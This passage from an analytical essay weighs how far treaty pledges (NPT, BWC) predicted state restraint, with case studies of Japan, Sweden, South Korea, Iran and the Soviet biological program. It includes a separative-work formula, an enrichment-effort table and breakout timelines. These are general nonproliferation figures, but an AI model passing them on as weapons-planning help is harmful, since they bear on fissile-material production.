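Jo and Gartzke's 13 seekers make it possible to calculate a ratio. The ratio excludes the five recognized nuclear powers because the treaty doesn't bar them from building nuclear weapons. The first test measures how well treaty membership at the end of 1970 predicted which states would run a weapons program in the following decades.

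Of the 57 members at that point, three were nuclear powers. Five of the other 54 ran a program after 1970: Iran, Iraq, Romania, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Excluding the nuclear powers, the world had roughly 130 states, of which 13 sought the bomb after 1970 and 117 did not. Members made up 5 of the 13 seekers and 49 of the 117 non-seekers.

The second test covers the whole period. By 2000 the treaty had 187 parties, 182 of them without recognized nuclear status. Nine of those 182 had sought nuclear weapons at some time, and the other 173 had not. Cuba was the only non-seeker outside the treaty. Of the 13 states that had sought weapons, six were members while their programs ran. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined only after ending their programs, so they count as non-members.

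The table repeats both tests with a wider coding that adds Algeria and Libya, the two states on Levite's "still trying" list.

| | 13 seekers | 15 seekers, with Algeria and Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Non-seekers that were members at the end of 1970 | 49 of 117 (42%) | 49 of 115 (43%) |
| Seekers that were members at the end of 1970 | 5 of 13 (38%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| **Likelihood ratio, 1970 list** | **1.1** | **1.3** |
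| Non-seekers that were members by 2000 | 173 of 174 (99%) | 171 of 172 (99%) |
| Seekers that were members while their program ran | 6 of 13 (46%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| **Likelihood ratio, whole period** | **2.2** | **1.9** |

Under the narrower coding, treaty membership in 1970 barely predicted whether a state would later seek the bomb. About 91% of members never did, compared with 89% of non-members. Many governments outside the treaty were simply slow to ratify it. West Germany and Japan, both capable of building a weapon, did not ratify until 1975 and 1976, and neither tried to build one.

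In 1970, nobody knew that nine in ten states would never seek a nuclear weapon. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A ratio near 1 should not have changed anyone's level of concern, whether or not they believed his warning.

The whole-period figure is more favorable to the treaty, partly because it allows non-seekers thirty years to join. Even so, knowing that a state joined raises the chance that it was not a seeker only from 93% to 97%. Staying outside was a much stronger sign that a state was a seeker. Of the eight states that never joined or were outside the treaty throughout their programs, only Cuba was not a seeker.

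The ratio is also higher for finished weapons than for programs. Of the four states that have acquired nuclear weapons since 1970 (India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), only North Korea was an NPT member during any part of its effort, so the ratio is about 4. A pledge was therefore better evidence that a state would not acquire a bomb than that it would not try to. This is the expected result if inspections and outside pressure stop some pledge-breaking states before they finish a weapon.

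All these ratios are fragile. South Korea's program and its ratification fall in the same calendar year, and counting it as a member that cheated lowers the ratio of 2.2 to 1.8. If the 13 seekers are treated as a sample of possible outcomes, the 95% confidence interval for 6 of 13 is 19% to 75%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.2. The ratio for finished weapons would halve if one more of the four were a violator.

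Undiscovered programs inside the treaty would make the true ratio even lower, as in the invented example. Iraq had been a member for over twenty years when coalition forces found its program in 1991. It had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb, and may have been less than a year from a test. A scholar coding the data in 1990 could have missed the program entirely.

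If five more NPT members ran undiscovered programs, the whole-period ratio would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6. It would take 22 such members to lower it to 1.2, far more than anyone seriously suspects. So NPT membership has probably been evidence of restraint over the whole period, though rather weak evidence.

The dates offer some support for the prediction that inspections make pledges more informative. After Iraq, the IAEA claimed the right to look for undeclared material and then, in 1997, added the additional protocol. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, every program inside the treaty had started by 1984. Syria's reactor is the clearest known case of a member's effort that came to light after the IAEA tightened its methods, and the agency largely missed it until Israel destroyed it. But the Cold War also ended in those years, so fewer governments may have wanted a bomb, and outsiders have had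 less time to find newer programs.

### Biological weapons

There is less evidence on biological weapons. W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University reviewed the published evidence for 1915 to 2015 and concluded that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons program. Most of the programs were small and unsophisticated, and many lasted only a short time. The number of active programs rose from zero in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990.

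That peak came fifteen years after the BWC entered into force. Between two and seven of the eight states were parties to it, depending on which of the suspected programs were real and who ran them. The Soviet Union and South Africa were parties and had programs in 1990. Iraq also had one, but it had only signed the convention and did not ratify it until 1991. The total number of programs since 1975 is higher than the 1990 count because Rhodesia, whose government was not a party, had a program in the late 1970s that ended before 1990.

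Roughly 110 of the world's 165 or so states had joined the treaty by 1990. If two of the eight states with programs were members, membership was about 2.75 times as common among states without a program as among states with one. If seven were members, the ratio was about 0.75, and joining was very weak evidence that a state had a program. The evidence is consistent with both. At most about 6% of members had programs in 1990, so nearly all of the pledges were true, but these numbers don't show whether membership helped distinguish states with programs from states without them.

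Counting states also treats very unequal programs as equal. The Soviet program counts the same as Rhodesia's, whose technical staff seems to have been one scientist and perhaps an assistant. A program that small could easily leave no trace. Reports can also overstate the number of programs. A British newspaper reported in 1991 that eleven countries were defying the ban, but Carus thinks at most eight were active in 1990.

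Historians must judge what counts as a weapons program. A 1993 list of warning signs, drawn up for the US Congress, starts with secret facilities, research on dangerous strains and small-scale production, and later includes munitions and stockpiles. Vaccine developers also do some of the early activities, so those signs alone don't prove a violation. A historian who requires evidence of weapons will find fewer violators than one who accepts suspicious research.

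Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang (2014) found that states tend to seek nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together, though states that already have nuclear weapons are less likely to seek the other two. If that is right, an observer should give less weight to a state's signature on the Biological Weapons Convention when that state is also trying to build a nuclear bomb.

Their data have drawn criticism for relying heavily on websites that list suspected programs, which often repeat one another. Carus checked the evidence behind the Libyan entry by tracking down each source, using an internet archive for pages that had disappeared. Biejan Poor Toulabi, who compiled a rival dataset, was similarly skeptical but disagreed with Carus about the status of some programs. The general pattern may well survive these corrections, since Iraq, one of the best-documented cases, sought nuclear, chemical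 and biological weapons at once. The Soviet Union is the main exception, because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads when it expanded its biological weapons program.

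## States that renounced the bomb but kept the means to make it

Japan and Tonga have both promised under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons, but Japan owns enough separated plutonium for thousands of them. Japan has nuclear latency, meaning it has the technology to make nuclear weapons but has not made any. A government that deliberately keeps this option open while declaring restraint is hedging. Because the NPT protects civilian nuclear work, it forbids neither latency nor hedging, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust a promise that a government could abandon quickly.

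### The slowest step to a bomb

The hardest part of making a bomb is getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium that formed in it.

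Power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because most of the effort goes into the first few percent. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and natural uranium, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, the formula gives these results:

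| Uranium enriched to | Work per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (fuel for Iran's Bushehr power reactor) | 138 | 65% |
| 20% | 192 | 89% |
| 60% | 209 | 97% |
| 90% | 214 | 100% |

A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has done about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and one with uranium enriched to 60% has done nearly all of it. Separated plutonium needs no enrichment. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium into bomb parts within days or weeks, depending on its chemical form. It would take one to three months starting from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already made and tested the other components, which it can do in small workshops that are easier to hide.

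Before scholars focused on these plants, they estimated latency from general signs of industrial capacity, such as steel output and the number of chemists. One such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the top score for 2001, though none of them could make bomb material. Sagan criticizes the loose counts that spread as a result. In 2005, for example, Greenpeace claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months.

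### How many latent states built a weapon

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) list 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. They investigated the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. The number in operation peaked in 1987, at 99 plants in 22 countries. About 40% of the 241 plants were laboratory-scale, so some of the 31 countries were much further from a bomb than others.

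Ten of the 31 countries acquired nuclear weapons. That share overstates the risk from a latent state that has made a pledge, because it includes the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes. Of the other 26 countries, five built weapons, and only North Korea had joined the treaty when it was working on them. The 21 that never acquired a weapon all joined at some point. So of 22 countries that made the NPT promise and had a plant at some time, one went on to build a bomb. A few, such as Norway, had closed their plants before they joined.

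Scholars' lists of NPT members that broke their pledge not to seek nuclear weapons together contain ten states. Nine of them, all but Syria, are among the 22 members that have had a plant able to make bomb material. That is 41% of the 22, compared with one of the more than 150 members that never had such a plant. But the plant was often part of the weapons program, so it was not always an independent warning that a program would follow.

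Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 22 built at least one plant with a military purpose, and ten of these went on to acquire weapons. None of the nine countries whose plants were purely civilian did so. Some of that contrast comes from hindsight, because evidence of a plant's military purpose often emerged only after a weapons program became known. Secrecy is easier to judge without knowing the outcome. Governments in 21 of the countries began at least one plant in secret, and Fuhrmann and Tkach think all 21 arguably had a dedicated weapons program.

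### What latency brings a state

If nuclear latency, meaning the means to make a bomb, protects a state, its government has less reason to build one. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that between 1945 and 2000, latent states were nearly 40% less likely than otherwise similar states to be the target of a militarized dispute. They describe the evidence as preliminary and leave open whether latency caused the difference. Mehta and Whitlark used several measures of latency and a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, and reached the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

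In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of a later book, Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might deter an attack. It can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, it might assemble one in time to retaliate later in a war, or it can leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one. Fuhrmann thinks each faces serious obstacles. For instance, an enemy can destroy the state's nuclear plants first, and has a reason to if the state seems close to a bomb.

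Latency may be more useful in bargaining. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state wins most from Washington with a moderate amount of latency. With too little, it cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, and with too much, it cannot credibly promise to stop. According to Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, states with unconcealed laboratory-scale plants also tended to receive more cooperative approaches from the United States.

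An enrichment plant alone is weak evidence that a government is keeping open the option to build a bomb, because some governments want enrichment for reasons unconnected with weapons. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that countries are therefore considering building their own plants in case fuel runs short.

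### Japan

In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed these Three Non-Nuclear Principles in 1971. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

Japan developed the most complete civilian fuel industry of any state without nuclear weapons. It opened a reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977 and a commercial enrichment plant at Rokkasho in 1992. A much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, under construction since 1993, had still not opened in 2025. At the end of 2023 Japan owned about 44.5 metric tons of separated plutonium. About 8.6 tons of it were in Japan, enough for more than a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to make into a reliable bomb than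 plutonium made for weapons, but it is usable. Most of the stock exists because Japan opened fewer reactors to burn it than it had planned. The whole stock is under IAEA safeguards.

Documents that emerged later showed that Japanese officials had considered building a bomb. In 1968 and 1970, scholars working for the prime minister's intelligence office wrote secret studies of whether Japan should do so. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* revealed the studies in 1994. The scholars concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium weapons, but that doing so would isolate it diplomatically and its crowded cities would remain vulnerable. A Foreign Ministry policy paper from 1969 recommended that Japan not have nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Sato had told the American ambassador in 1964 that having the bomb was common sense if a rival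 had one, and in 1969 he privately called the non-nuclear principles nonsense.

Sato's promise to keep nuclear weapons out of Japan was untrue when he made it. A Foreign Ministry panel later found that Japanese governments had secretly let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports. But nobody has found evidence that Japan tried to produce a weapon, and the secret studies advised against it. Sato's private remarks suggested that Japan might try, so in this case they predicted its conduct worse than the public pledge did.

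Japan is now reviewing its three non-nuclear principles. In October 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that Japan still upheld them but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in its main security documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). News On Japan's *Japan Considers Emergency Exception to Nuclear Weapons Ban* reported that by November the government was considering a formal exception to let nuclear weapons into the country in a national emergency. The government plans to finish revising the documents by the end of the year.

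Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for the Chinese state news agency, calls an exception for American weapons the easiest first step toward a Japanese bomb. That is possible, and Lu quotes the defense minister's call to discuss nuclear policy "without taboos". But a government that is surer of American protection has less need for its own weapons. Dropping the ban on production, or reducing inspectors' access to Japan's plutonium, would be much stronger evidence that Japan intended to build a bomb.

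### Sweden

Sweden renounced nuclear weapons after more than a decade of research. Its defense research institute, FOA, began studying them in 1945, and by the mid-1950s the military wanted them. The governing Social Democrats were split, and in 1958 the government avoided a decision by allowing FOA to study protection against nuclear weapons but refusing it a program to design them. In 1968 Sweden signed the NPT, which it ratified in 1970, and parliament gave up the weapons option.

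Sweden had meanwhile built natural-uranium reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium, and FOA ran a small plutonium laboratory. But Sweden's civilian program depended on American supplies, and the United States required inspections in return, so Sweden could not easily have diverted the material to a weapon.

In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that Swedish nuclear weapons research had continued until 1972 under the label of protection research. Two years later a government inquiry largely cleared FOA, the defence research institute, because the officials who wrote FOA's instructions had left the limits of protection research vague. Thomas Jonter, a historian who worked in the Swedish archives, concluded that some of the research went well beyond what protection required. The boundary between protection and weapons research was always uncertain, because a physicist has to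 know roughly how a bomb works to know what it would do to Swedish troops.

This research overlapped with the NPT for about two years, while FOA was winding it down. Sweden closed the plutonium laboratory and the heavy-water reactor that could have supplied a bomb, although an observer who learned of the research in 1970 might have predicted one. In 2012 Sweden shipped its last 3.3 kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States. Since joining NATO in 2024, it has also been allied with nuclear-armed states.

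### South Korea

South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until April 1975. In between, the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country, and President Park Chung-hee set up a secret weapons program. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In June 1975, two months after ratification, Park told an American journalist that the country would develop its own bomb if it lost American nuclear protection.

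American officials had noticed South Korea's weapons program by late 1974, and they threatened to withhold reactor loans and reconsider the alliance. South Korea canceled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in January 1976. According to a declassified 1978 CIA study, President Park Chung-hee did not suspend the weapons work until December 1976. By this account, the program ran for about twenty months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Jo and Gartzke's end date of 1975 is a year too early, and South Korea belongs on the list of members that broke their pledge not to build nuclear weapons.

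In a joint declaration that took effect in 1992, South and North Korea promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, a promise that went further than the NPT requires. North Korea broke the agreement by building both. In 2004, after accepting the additional protocol, South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it had never declared. Its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%.

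The IAEA's board expressed serious concern about South Korea's experiments but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The quantities of material were thousands of times too small for a weapon, and South Korean officials said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. Even so, the experiments broke the country's promise to report nuclear work, and the enrichment work also broke its 1992 pledge. Inspectors found out about the experiments because the government had agreed to stricter inspections.

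South Korea now wants its own enrichment and reprocessing plants. Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, writes that it sought advance American consent for both activities when the two countries revised their nuclear cooperation agreement in 2015, but did not get it. Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump agreed at a summit in October 2025 to widen South Korea's rights to enrich and reprocess. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, reports that formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began in June 2026. In July the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment there after a two-year study. The Korea Times (2026), in *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights*, demanded equal treatment for South Korea.

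Seoul says it wants to make nuclear fuel for its large reactor fleet and planned nuclear-powered submarines. The government says it does not want a weapon, but opinion polls regularly find that about 70% of South Koreans favor a national bomb. Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations with Washington (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). American consent would make South Korea's fuel plants legal and open to inspection, but it would also shorten the time the country would need to build a bomb if it changed its mind.

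### Iran

Iran has promised restraint under the NPT since 1970, and on religious grounds since the early 2000s. In 2005 its delegation told the IAEA that the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had issued a religious ruling, or fatwa, against producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons. Khamenei's public statements varied. In a much-quoted message from 2010, he called the use of such weapons forbidden but did not mention production. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, argues that the ruling banned only the use of nuclear weapons and that officials misrepresented it as a ban on the weapons themselves.

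An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, in 2002. The United States, Britain and France revealed another in 2009, under a mountain at Fordow. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted close inspection. It stayed within the main limits for a year after the United States withdrew in 2018, then abandoned them step by step. It began enriching to 60% in 2021, though its power reactor uses fuel enriched to only 4.5%.

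Intelligence records and inspections later showed that Iran had run an organized weapons program, the Amad Plan, until 2003. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted this work in the autumn of 2003 under international pressure. In 2015 the IAEA reported that some related activities had continued after 2003, but that it had no credible signs of any after 2009. Files that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 described plans for five warheads.

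The NPT pledge was therefore false for several years. The religious declaration is harder to assess, because Iranian officials publicized it at about the time the program stopped. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, so the declaration may have been true about weapons work but misleading about how close Iran was to being able to build a bomb. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs after a little more enrichment.

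On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since the strikes, Iran has let inspectors into only the Bushehr power plant. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, but also affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions permit.

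Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this refusal whether or not Iran is building. Inspectors who located the uranium would also be locating a target.

A second war followed in 2026. A strike in February killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Sharifi, in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, writes that Khamenei's death may not have invalidated the fatwa but has weakened the taboo. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the Supreme Leader, called a review of withdrawing from the NPT an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). Ten days later a senior general, Mohammad Jafar Asadi, said that religious rulings on making the bomb could change with circumstances but stressed that this was for clerics to decide, the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026)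 reported.

Not all of the leadership agrees. President Masoud Pezeshkian still supports a peaceful nuclear policy, and Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the national security council, said the government had made no new decision. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which summarizes a *New York Times* report, quotes the analyst Mohammad Ali Shabani as saying of Khamenei's policy of ambiguity that Iranians "paid for a bomb they didn't have".

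### Preparation or insurance

Some observers see a government's continued ability to build a bomb as a sign that its pledge was insincere. They think it wanted a weapon, or expected to want one, and made the promise to get foreign technology and avoid sanctions while it prepared. Others think this ability makes governments more willing to give the pledge, because a government with dangerous neighbors can give up the bomb more easily if it knows it could still build one should its allies desert it. Forcing such a government to close its plants might then make it less willing to keep its promise.

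A large fuel industry fits either explanation, and so does a secret policy study, since any careful government would examine its options before renouncing a weapon, as Japan did. Work with no civilian purpose, such as designing warheads or testing the explosives that compress a bomb's core, is more useful evidence. If it continues after the pledge, especially on the orders of national leaders, it is hard to explain as insurance. South Korea continued such work after its pledge until 1976, and Iran did so until 2003. Sweden is a doubtful case, and historians have found no evidence that Japan did such work after its pledge.

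Whether a state hides its nuclear plants also helps show whether it wants a bomb or only the option to build one. A state that wants only the option gains from letting rivals see its capability, because a hidden plant neither deters them nor wins concessions. Japan built its plants openly and under inspection, whereas others revealed Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran's defenders answer that it had reason to hide them, since they might be bombed. Israel had destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites strengthened this argument.

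How a government responds when it can get security in another way also helps show why it wanted the bomb. Sweden let its option lapse once it no longer saw a use for the weapon. South Korea gave up reprocessing to keep its American alliance, which suggests that Park wanted the bomb mainly as a substitute for the alliance. Iran accepted tight limits in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions and kept to the main ones for a year after the United States stopped honoring the deal. That looks more like what Volpe describes as bargaining with latency than a determined race to a weapon. But enriching uranium to 60% was a poor choice for a government that wanted only insurance, because it saved little time compared with 20% and alarmed Iran's enemies much more.

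If states keep the means to make a bomb as insurance, their pledges not to build one depend on the threats they face staying below some level, and a state should be likely to build once the threat passes that level. Japan has not built a bomb despite six North Korean nuclear tests, but it still has American protection. Iran has no such ally and has now been through two wars. If Mehta and Whitlark are right that the ability to build a bomb attracts pressure without deterring attack, Iran's leaders have learned that this ability protects them poorly, and they may decide either that the plants were a mistake or that they stopped too soon.

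Outsiders get less warning from states that can already make bomb material than from other states. If a government without a fuel industry changes its mind, inspectors and intelligence agencies have years to notice. If it has separated plutonium or uranium enriched to 60% in store, they could have only a few weeks, so even an honest pledge needs more frequent checks. Inspectors can still make those checks in Japan, but the IAEA cannot say where Iran's 60% uranium is.

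## The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet promise not to build biological weapons was false. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972 and then ran what Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls by far the world's largest biological weapons program. Russia admitted this in 1992 and later retracted the admission. Japan and Sweden, by contrast, kept a route to the bomb open while promising not to build one, and historians can still argue about what their leaders intended.

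The Soviet biological weapons program certainly existed, but its size is less certain and the motives behind it are partly guesswork. According to Zilinskas, documents from the time of its creation are still secret, and the officers who ran it have spoken about it only to deny it. Historians depend mostly on scientists from its civilian half, who did not have the clearance to learn why leaders made their decisions. Historians also have reports from Western visitors and some papers from the last years of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

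### How a failing program was revived

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but the program had stalled by the late 1960s. Many generals thought nuclear weapons had made them unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because until 1964 Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later joined the program, said that the high command had considered closing it. The Soviet Union might plausibly have given up biological weapons around the time Nixon did.

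Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, helped change the generals' minds. He knew that Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms, and he seems to have concluded that Soviet leaders would pay to catch up only if they expected weapons from it. A remark attributed to him holds that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum on the military need for the new biology.

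Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine, and the account of the memorandum is second-hand. But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed for their 2012 history of the program named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the money and power that came with them.

Ovchinnikov's military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had directed the army's biological work since the 1950s and needed a new reason to keep it going. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had only pretended to stop their weapons research and had moved it into universities and private companies. Brezhnev left most military decisions to the defense ministry, so the support of the General Staff mattered more than any debate in the Politburo.

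It is hard to tell how many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Weapons scientists had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the American program continued. But the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that it didn't. Leitenberg, in testimony to the US Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), notes that their agencies never found a site where such work could have taken place. He also concluded from interviews that an American disinformation campaign that falsely hinted at a continuing program did not sway the Soviet decision. The suspicion may have been sincere among junior officials and mostly convenient for senior ones.

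The military benefits the Soviets expected are also partly conjecture. Scientists who had worked alongside officers thought the weapons were meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear war or against China, whose much larger population worried the General Staff after the border clashes of 1969. Yuri Kalinin, who directed the civilian part of the program, said Moscow saw germ weapons as a cheap way to surprise the Americans. Surprise required keeping the weapons secret, so they could not deter an enemy.

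Pledges are likely to hold more often when a government sees little military use in a weapon, but that judgment can change quickly. Soviet generals saw little use for germ weapons in the late 1960s, and an outsider who knew this would have had good reason to expect restraint. Within about two years, a few well-placed people with their own reasons for wanting a program changed the generals' view.

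### Signing and expanding at the same time

The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons, then changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators wrote the final text. They removed two British provisions, on-site inspections and a ban on research, that would have made a weapons program harder to hide.

| Year | In public | In secret |
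|---|---|---|
| 1971 | The government accepts a separate treaty on biological weapons. | The party and government order a new weapons program based on genetic engineering. |
| 1972 | It signs the BWC on 10 April. | It creates a council under the Academy of Sciences to supervise the weapons work. |
| 1973–74 | It promotes biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. | It founds Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, to carry out much of the program. |
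| 1975 | The treaty takes effect in March. A Soviet diplomat says that the country has no biological weapons. | The council approves a plan to develop more effective weapons by genetic engineering. |

Leitenberg puts the decision to expand the program at the very end of 1971, while Zilinskas says only that it came between 1969 and 1971. Either way, the Soviet government made the decision before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, so its promise was false when it signed. Accounts also differ on whether Biopreparat dates to 1973 or 1974, though the secret order of 1971 had already called for it.

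The treaty did not become binding until 1975, so the Soviet Union broke a public promise before it broke international law. It had three years to shut the program down before then, but it built the program up instead.

### How big the program was

The Soviet program employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, while Iraq's employed about 500, according to Smithson's 2025 comparison of the two, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. About 30,000 of the Soviet workers were employed by Biopreparat and 15,000 by the 15th Directorate, the defense ministry department that managed the program. Another 10,000 worked for the agriculture ministry on weapons against crops and livestock. The remaining 10,000 or so worked for the Academy of Sciences, the health ministry and other organizations.

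The number of sites depends on what counts as part of the program. Smithson's breakdown includes just under 40 Biopreparat facilities, about a dozen military institutes, six agricultural sites, five academy institutes and about a dozen sites under the health ministry. These add up to about 75, so the total of 40 to 50 presumably leaves out institutes that did only some work for the program. Leitenberg also gives 40 to 50, not counting a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

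Much of this detail comes from Ken Alibek, a military doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and published a memoir in 1999. Two of the three works that Smithson cites for the headcount draw on him. Alibek was one of the few people with access to the whole program, but the CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce, or did produce, in a year.

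Other evidence supports part of Alibek's account. American teams that later visited a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan were astonished by its capacity. Leitenberg, who is more cautious than Alibek, still counts at least seven or eight plants meant to start up if a major war seemed likely. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from confusing what the plants could make with what they made.

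Leitenberg and Smithson also disagree about how the weapons would have reached their targets. Smithson, relying partly on Alibek, writes that the military planned to deliver germs by long-range missile. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead and says that the aircraft that carried biological weapons could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. If he is right, the program threatened Europe and China far more than it did the United States. He also writes that in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older types and contained nothing from the genetic work that had justified the expansion.

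Alibek is probably reliable on how the program was organized, because other scientists and Western visitors described it similarly. His production figures are better read as upper limits.

### How officials kept the secret

Most scientists joined the program to do what looked like ordinary disease research. They noticed odd rules, such as a ban on talking to colleagues in the next laboratory, and unusually heavy security at nearby buildings. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of access. Scientists at the second level were told that their work would defend the country against an aggressive American program. At the third level they learned that it was offensive, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons. Hardly anyone knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

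Most of the 65,000 staff could therefore have sincerely denied working on weapons. Those who knew about the weapons work had signed secrecy pledges, lived in closed towns that did not appear on maps, and expected severe punishment if they quit. The KGB watched them, and censors controlled the press. Zilinskas writes that the program had a higher secrecy classification than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was illegal.

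The civilian cover worked partly because many Biopreparat sites really did make medicines and veterinary products, some of them for export. Soviet officials called this kind of cover a "legend". A foreign customer who became suspicious would have found a working pharmaceutical business. Satellite analysts also had little evidence, since the factory buildings at Stepnogorsk did not look like weapons plants from outside. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in what they call a dead zone for arms control, and the Soviet program shows how a government could exploit the ambiguity between civilian and military use on a huge scale.

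The diplomats who denied the program may not have known about it, as is often assumed, since only a small number of officials had clearance. This may well be true of the diplomat who spoke in 1975, though no available document settles what he knew. Papers from 1990 show that the foreign minister and at least one of his deputies were by then discussing the concealment, while party staff insisted that the deputy had no right to reveal anything. The difference hardly matters to an outsider, because a diplomat deceived by his own government will sound as sincere as one who is telling the truth.

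Leitenberg says that the military also routinely lied to the Politburo, and the surviving papers include a misleading history of the program written for Gorbachev.

### Warning signs before 1979

Western governments had clues about the Soviet program long before they had proof. In 1938 the Soviet defense chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against any enemy who used them first. His statement was consistent with the Soviet reservation to the Geneva Protocol, and Western newspapers reported it. Soviet leaders considered it a serious indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

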